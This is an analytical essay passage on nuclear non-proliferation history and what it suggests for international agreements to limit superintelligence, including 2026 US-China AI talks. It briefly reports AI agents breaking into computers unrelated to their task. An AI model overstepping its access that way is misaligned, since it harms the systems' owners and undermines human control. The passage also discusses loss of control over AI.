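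Many more states have considered building nuclear weapons than have acquired them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 that at least explored a weapons programme. Fourteen went no further. The other seventeen launched programmes (sixteen, according to a summary by one of the two centres behind the study), and ten of those acquired weapons they could deliver. Of these ten states, South Africa later disarmed and the other nine still have nuclear weapons.

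Kennedy said that nuclear weapons would spread unless governments acted, so the lower number of nuclear states does not prove him wrong or show which government actions helped. American intelligence made a similar forecast after India's first test in 1974, naming ten more countries with the means and motive to follow. According to an essay on the American history site Bunk, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

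### What the treaty offered

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. The five that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but commit to pursuing disarmament (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are not acquiring weapons either.

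The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. They had failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946, but could agree in 1968 because the new rules hardly restrained either of them. Both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries, above all West Germany.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members do not divert civilian material to weapons. The agency sets its detection targets by how long a state would need to turn each material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, of plutonium in used fuel within three months, and of natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. This applies the response window from the previous section, since inspectors have to check more often when a state would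 need less time to build a bomb.

For its first two decades, the inspection system concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a member in good standing, had run a secret nuclear programme, partly at sites inspectors had visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives it wider access, but members can choose whether to accept it.

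Inspection has been most effective where both sides had already lost interest in the race. Argentina and Brazil had each worked on technology that could produce bomb material. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Civilian governments had by then replaced military ones in both countries, and each country mainly needed proof that the other had stopped, as in an assurance game.

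### What happened to the latecomers

| State | First nuclear test | Joined the NPT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1960 | 1992 | Recognised nuclear power |
| China | 1964 | 1992 | Recognised nuclear power |
| India | 1974 | Never | Armed, allowed civilian nuclear trade since 2008 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never | Armed |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never | Armed, but does not confirm it |
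| South Africa | None confirmed | 1991 | Dismantled six bombs |
| South Korea | None | 1975 | Gave up its programme |
| Taiwan | None | 1970 | Gave up its programme |
| North Korea | 2006 | 1985, left in 2003 | Armed |

South Korea began work on nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, when the withdrawal of an American division made President Park Chung-hee doubt that the United States would keep protecting the country. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to block loans for South Korea's power reactors and to reconsider the whole alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

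Taiwan also stopped its nuclear weapons work under American pressure in the 1970s but later resumed it in secret. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, escaped to the United States. The Americans then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. They caught the second attempt because they had a source near the top of the project, and they could stop it because Taiwan depended on them for its defence.

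South Africa built its bombs in secret under apartheid. By 1989, it no longer had much use for them because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending and the white government was preparing to negotiate with its opponents. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to take the bombs apart, and South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. He told the public only in 1993. Foreign pressure over apartheid mattered, but no other government forced him to give up the bombs.

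France and China stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than two decades, then joined without giving up any warheads. The treaty already allowed them to join as nuclear powers, so membership gave them legal standing and required little of them. Their case shows that a holdout may eventually accept a rule that lets it keep the capability it refused to give up.

India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. The device it tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended nuclear cooperation in response, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls. After India tested again in 1998, the United States imposed economic sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years. By 2008 the United States wanted India as a partner against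 China and persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from their rules, which let it regain access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. A large country with a long time horizon could reasonably conclude that it only had to outlast the punishment.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later defected from it. In 1992, inspectors found that its plutonium declarations did not match their measurements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year, suspended the withdrawal, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and new reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

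The other states had known about the danger for fourteen years, so late detection does not explain the failure. An attack on North Korea could have started a war in which its artillery shelled Seoul. China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, did not want it to collapse. In the formula for deterrence, the high chance of detecting the breakout was offset by the very low chance that anyone would act forcefully enough.

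### Why threats stopped some programmes before they began

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions deterred some states from starting nuclear programmes, an effect that is missed by counting only the few programmes they ended. He compiled new data on American sanctions against nuclear programmes, analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Before the late 1970s, a state could doubt that the United States would punish it for seeking nuclear weapons. Congress then passed laws that made sanctions likely, and Miller finds that this helped to reduce the rate at which states pursued them.

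The effect of threatened American sanctions depends on how much a state relies on the United States for trade and protection. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to each of two states, and sanctions would mean a loss of 20 for a dependent state and 4 for an isolated one. If each state puts the chance of sanctions at 20 percent, the expected losses are 4 and 0.8, and both start programmes. If the chance rises to 80 percent, the expected losses are 16 and 3.2, so the dependent state stays out, but the isolated state still starts a programme despite the likely sanctions.

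The threat of sanctions has stopped half of the programmes, but an observer who looks only at imposed sanctions would see a single case and count it as a failure. Miller calls this a selection effect. It also explains why the threat seldom ends a programme that is already running, because a state that has started one has usually taken the sanctions into account.

States can misjudge the risk of sanctions, though. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Pakistan and Taiwan to argue that a credible threat can also halt a programme already under way if the state is dependent and had underestimated that risk. In his example, a dependent state that started a programme expecting a 20 percent chance of sanctions would stop on learning that the chance was really 80 percent.

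The timing fits his argument. Brown University's Nicholas Miller notes that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. But many other things changed in those decades. Statistics can also only roughly separate the effect of dependence on America from that of American protection, because the countries with most to lose from American sanctions often had American troops or promises to protect them, and so had less need of a bomb.

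The threats also depend on politics in Washington. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American policy to the country's military, economic and nuclear-energy power, and to agreement between its parties, which made its promises believable beyond a single presidency. A reviewer of Miller's later book for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, asks whether that agreement can survive partisan conflict, citing President Trump's rejection of his predecessor's Iran deal. Miller (2019) recommends quick and substantial relief for states that accept a bargain. A threat works only if a state believes that complying will spare it, and mistaken attacks would undermine the same belief under MAIM.

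### Other reasons to abstain

According to a Stanton Foundation memo, most accounts of why states seek or forgo nuclear weapons treat the NPT as irrelevant or marginal. A state that signs may never have wanted a bomb, just as countries signed the IMF's Article VIII after they had already removed their currency restrictions. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably restrained some states, but other members would have gone without a bomb anyway.

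Some states had a protector instead. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) studies West Germany, Japan, South Korea and several smaller cases. Lanoszka agrees with Miller that keeping an ally from starting a nuclear programme is easier than ending one, but thinks coercion mattered less than many scholars believe. American troops stationed on the ally's territory did much to make protection credible, and South Korea's programme began when some of them left.

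Another explanation is domestic politics. Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* that leaders who stake their political survival on foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear programmes because these drive both away. Leaders who rely on closed economies and nationalism have less to lose. This could explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons and Japan did not, but it overlaps with Miller's account, since open economies are also the easiest to punish.

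Many programmes went badly. Jacques Hymans calculated that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about seventeen, even though the technology was by then better understood. He blames political leaders for interfering with their scientists. Export controls may have added to the delay, and a delayed programme is more likely to face a change of government, a foreign threat or an informer.

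South Korea stopped pursuing nuclear weapons, but it is hard to pick a single cause. It depended on American trade, had American troops on its soil, wanted export-led growth and could not build a plutonium plant without foreign help. Each of these is a reason to expect it to stop. Together they are much stronger evidence that a state will stop than any one alone, but a state to which none of them applies is also far harder to restrain.

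### The regime in 2026

Members review the NPT every five years, though the pandemic postponed one conference to 2022. The latest conference ended in May 2026 without agreement, as had the two before it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three broke down over a single regional dispute. Goodman thinks review conferences cannot ignore such disputes but should not focus on them.

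At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the dispute was this time over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the draft included a statement that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted that the text criticize Iran. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president saw that he had no consensus and never put the draft to the members.

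He had already cut much of its content in search of a compromise. The final version did not mention North Korea's weapons. It also asked little of the five recognised nuclear powers, which quarrelled in public but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific commitments to disarm. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both their resistance and the war with Iran. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February.

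The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) stays in force when a conference fails, and North Korea is still the only member to have left. But *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that governments voice strong support for the treaty, while their later actions support it only weakly. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

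Iran could become the second state to leave the NPT. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported in November that Iran would not discuss renewed inspections while the United States threatened to attack it. Seventeen months after the June 2025 bombing, inspectors still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. Later that month, TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quoted a senior Iranian lawmaker as saying that members of parliament had drafted withdrawal bills and would pass them once the state decided to leave. A state can withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

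The United States threatens Iran with force to keep it from building a bomb, but Iran now cites those threats as a reason to keep inspectors out, which makes it harder to know whether Iran is building one.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Non-proliferation worked best on states that were behind, had not yet committed to building a weapon and depended on a stronger power. The likely last movers on superintelligence are the United States and China, which are ahead of everyone else, already have large programmes and depend on outsiders much less. American threats could plausibly keep a smaller ally out of the race, as they kept South Korea from building nuclear weapons. But the NPT never required the leading nuclear powers to stop before they had the weapon. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have required the Soviet Union to do so.

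Restraint on AI requires states to give up more civilian value than nuclear restraint did. A power reactor like Iran's at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to about 4.5 percent, while bombs normally use uranium enriched to around 90 percent. A state can have nuclear electricity without coming close to a weapon, so the NPT could offer civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. With AI, the forbidden system may be the next version of a profitable product.

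A civilian industry can also make a state easier to restrain. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that civilian nuclear programmes make weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more costly to the state. A country whose AI companies rent foreign data centres or import their chips has similar weaknesses. The United States has few of these weaknesses, and China is trying to get rid of its own.

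Nuclear work is easier to recognise than forbidden AI development. Each bomb needs its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, and seismic stations can detect an underground test. No comparable signal shows that a model has passed a dangerous level of capability. Controls on advanced chips could be tighter than those on uranium at first, but better algorithms would gradually weaken the chip controls.

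The world could also accept that India and Pakistan had nuclear weapons and concentrate on preventing their use. With superintelligence, however, the most important stage is building it, as explained in the discussion of the nuclear taboo. Recognising a few states as legitimate owners of superintelligence, as the NPT recognised five nuclear powers, would not remove the danger of losing control of it.

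The bomb also did not give its first owner the lasting dominance that many people expect from superintelligence. The United States had a monopoly for four years and never compelled the Soviet Union to give up its programme. It had fewer than 200 bombs when the monopoly ended, and using them would have meant another world war. North Korea's weapons protect its government from attack but have not given it control over South Korea. Rivals usually had years to adjust to a new nuclear power. If superintelligence spread as slowly and gave each owner mainly the power to defend itself, a late entrant would be much less alarming. The threat of sanctions would also deter less if superintelligence gave the winner a decisive advantage within months. In the example based on Miller's argument, even the dependent state would be tempted to start if the prize were worth 100 instead of 10, although it would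 certainly lose 20 to sanctions.

Unlike nuclear weapons in 1968, superintelligence does not exist yet, so an AI agreement could apply the same limit to everyone and avoid the complaint that kept India out of the 1968 treaty. States would still differ in how quickly they could build it if they abandoned the agreement, and a state that was behind might suspect, as Stalin did, that a freeze would preserve the other side's lead.

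The greatest difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence is how many failures the world can tolerate. Ten states acquired nuclear weapons, and non-proliferation still counts as a success because twenty others might have. Suppose five states could build superintelligence and each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying with an agreement. The chance that all five would comply is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each state would need about a 98 percent chance of complying.

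## Agreements proposed for AI and what governments have accepted

Researchers have drafted an agreement meant to prevent any state from developing superintelligence. Governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other when something goes wrong.

### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI team's plan for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs it. Other powerful states, or states with special leverage over AI, could join later, but the council would stay small so it could change the rules quickly.

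The plan starts with the United States and China because they are furthest ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A deal between the two governments would therefore give them some time, but not much, to bring in other countries.

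The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring, and it would leave smaller ones alone. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised Washington in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models, but no company could repeat either of these training runs. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

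Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Members would track new chips as factories made them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

Under a limit of 16 chips, a small private cluster poses little danger by itself. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. If half of that capacity does useful work, 16 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. But a state that secretly linked a hundred such clusters could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, using chips worth about $50 million, a small sum for a great power.

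The limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. If training became three times as efficient every year, the coalition would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² within four years to hold capability constant. A single unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could complete a run of that size in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the monitoring. They would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which makes the ban much harder to verify than the rules on chips.

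The coalition could also offer security to states that joined and impose visa bans on those that refused, in addition to the shared computing power and sanctions already described. If none of this worked, the coalition would disrupt the dangerous project. If the United States or China itself broke out of the agreement, only the other would be strong enough to respond, and the two would be running the council together.

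Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian control. They also admit that the political will does not exist, and include a version that governments could introduce in stages.

They point out that a government could support a halt even if it doesn't fear losing control of AI, because a halt would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and war. These other benefits could persuade more governments to join. But a government that joined to protect jobs would have less reason to hold back if it later saw a chance to build superintelligence first.

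### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan and thinks it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict that it will happen.

MIRI would restrict both computing power and research. Plan A lets computing power grow but tries to hold back better algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding chips. It would also make AI companies' ideas public. Progress should be more predictable because new data centres are easier to see than new algorithms. But as computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to succeed, as Gan's test of the plan showed.

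Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed most about publishing the research. One feared that researchers who shared their work freely would find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, making controls on large data centres useless. This reader wanted to restrict advanced work to people with security clearances and make passing it on a serious crime. Chinese officials and researchers would be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones.

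Another reader objected that both governments would then know the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. The agreement would last only if each government feared the technology enough to hold back even though its rival might be cheating. That requires far more fear than a pause that both sides can check. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it requires more than five times as much between equal rivals. The critic accepted that secrecy would only delay disaster, but still thought the delay worthwhile.

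One of the plan's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, or whether a company's argument that its system is safe is sound. He was open to stricter rules if governments became willing to adopt them and somebody found a way to reduce the harm.

The seriousness of the critic's fear depends on whether a small team could make such a discovery. One reader thought it unlikely because about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, controls on data centres would also slow most research on algorithms, but the remaining 10 percent could still include such a discovery.

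The same reader understood the plan to assume that the treaty will eventually collapse and the race resume. On that assumption, slowing down is useful only if research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, advances faster than AI's capabilities while the treaty lasts. A temporary slowdown requires less of governments than a halt lasting decades. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing in any year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 28 percent chance of lasting twenty-five. Expecting the treaty to end also gives both states a reason to prepare for its collapse, and their preparations could look a lot like plans to break out of it.

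People who worked on the scenario disagree about whether Plan A is the best choice. The scenario's alternative, Plan S, aims to gain more than 25 years, and one author wrote that it might be better. A contributor preferred either Plan S or a different version of Plan A that restricts the supply of computing power but lets algorithms advance. He guessed that in many circumstances this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

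### Safety without a shared limit

Both plans depend on two governments that want limits. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) assumes that binding agreements with real penalties are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would keep developing AI and reduce the risks in its own interest, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange warnings and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities.

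The United States can offer more established research on the safety of the most advanced systems, and China can offer four years' experience of making companies register and test their models. China's early rules served mainly to control information online, and Sheehan does not want the United States to copy them, but he thinks it could learn from the system for registering and testing models.

Some safety techniques also make a model more capable. Sheehan would want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Adopting it is sensible if both countries are going to keep racing, but could make a halt harder to reach if it reduced the risk enough that a government no longer preferred to stop.

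The exchanges would also show each side how the other thinks. Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe their Chinese counterparts when they claim to take a risk very seriously, but he argues that a long conversation often reveals whether someone has thought seriously about it. This could help if both governments were worried but would otherwise race because each wrongly thought the other dismissed the risk, though it would not reveal whether either had a secret project.

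Sheehan also insists that the United States should not relax its chip controls in return for Chinese work on safety, and should walk away if relaxed controls are all China wants. This would rule out the sort of inducement that helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol. He argues that safety work fails when it is done as a grudging concession. This is convincing for research, but less so for a cap on computing power, because a government can keep to a cap without enthusiasm.

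He accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Others doubt that governments will go further soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in America's lead made him more willing to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

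### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and Sheehan reports that their governments then agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in September in the United States, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session.

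These people are senior enough to make deals, but the arrangement ties AI safety to trade. A dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks, and either side might be tempted to bargain in the way Sheehan warns against.

Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government published its own account of the agreement. Both accounts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said it would be "in November 2026".

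The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on his wording, the Straits Times reported, but the Chinese text kept "AI". An American official who speaks of a dialogue on superintelligence therefore means talks about AI in general, not about whether anyone should build systems that far exceed human abilities.

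Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the dialogue between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November,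 for the third time that year.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place, and no result from it has been established. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as due that month. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were likely to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

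### What a warning channel can do

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into computers that had nothing to do with their task. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche asking what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. The channel is meant for such cases, in which one government would have to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

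A phone call alone would not be very convincing. Suppose China finds American AI agents in its power grid and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they got there by accident. An innocent American government would call to explain, but most deliberate attackers would also call and claim an accident. If 90 percent of them would, the call raises China's estimate only to about 82 percent. If the caller also has to hand over records of what the agents did, and only 20 percent of attackers could fake them, the estimate rises to about 95 percent.

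The two governments therefore need to settle what each must report. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed the questions left open after the September talks: which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. The commentary also called for the two sides to agree on definitions of a "major" risk and a "serious" loss of control. People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian that the two countries had left specific issues for November because time was short in September.

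A good channel would also make deterrence a little easier by preventing mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of a mistaken attack from 10 percent to 2 percent would lower the required chance of stopping a real breakout from 55 percent to 51 percent.

But a government reports only what it chooses to report. The channel could help with an accident that both sides want to contain, though it would not reveal a secret programme.

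### Where Trump and Xi stand

In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is a clear statement of concern from the leader of one of the two likely last movers, but it includes no limit on what China will build. In the same official account, Trump discusses relations between the countries and Taiwan, but not AI.

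At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and added that "we have to be careful". This was somewhat more cautious than in September, when he called fear of AI a hoax, but it leaves little room for an international limit.

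The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both governments fully complied, the agreement would limit only how armed forces use AI, not how capable AI may become.

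Bessent also argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. He said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The fewer American chips China buys, the less the United States can threaten to withhold if China breaks an agreement.

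### Who is asking for more

Some of the people building AI want their governments to do more. Amodei, who heads one of the leading American AI companies, called in September for slower gains in capability. Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay three days after the Shenzhen summit. VOA quotes him as saying it is "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He wanted researchers to depart from the "default path", a much vaguer request than a limit on training.

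Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in Congress, shared Wang's essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She is only one member, and the president takes the opposite view.

American companies could slow down together without waiting for their government, but a promise among them would not bind anyone in China.

Most other governments are not part of the bilateral dialogue. They could speak at the United Nations meeting in Geneva, but Trump's remarks about "globalist regulation" suggest that the United States would resist giving the UN the leading role China wants for it. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have more leverage through their role in the supply of advanced chips, and could use it to claim a seat on the council in the MIRI draft. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say, but did not name any.

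### How much of an agreement exists

The table compares what restraint would require with what the American and Chinese governments had publicly committed to by the beginning of December 2026.

| Condition | Official commitment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the risk | To exchange views on risks and benefits | An agreed definition of a serious risk |
| A common limit | None announced | A cap on computing power, capability or research |
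| Verification | None announced | Declarations of chips, inspections, a way to challenge false claims |
| Warning of accidents | To set up an incident channel | Definitions, deadlines and evidence to share |
| Agreed response to a breakout | None announced | Penalties, and who would carry them out |
| Enough members | Talks between the two most important states | A promise of restraint from either of them |

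The two conditions with some official support, a shared view of the risk and a warning of accidents, are also the least demanding, because neither requires a government to give up anything it is building. The others have to come in order. Governments must agree on a limit before inspectors can check compliance, and there must be a way to establish a breach before anyone can fairly punish it.

Testing is the most promising item on the agenda. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods, and the Caixin article proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared tests could eventually help governments define a limit by helping them tell which capabilities are too dangerous. But a rule about release would not stop a laboratory from using an unreleased model to design the next one.
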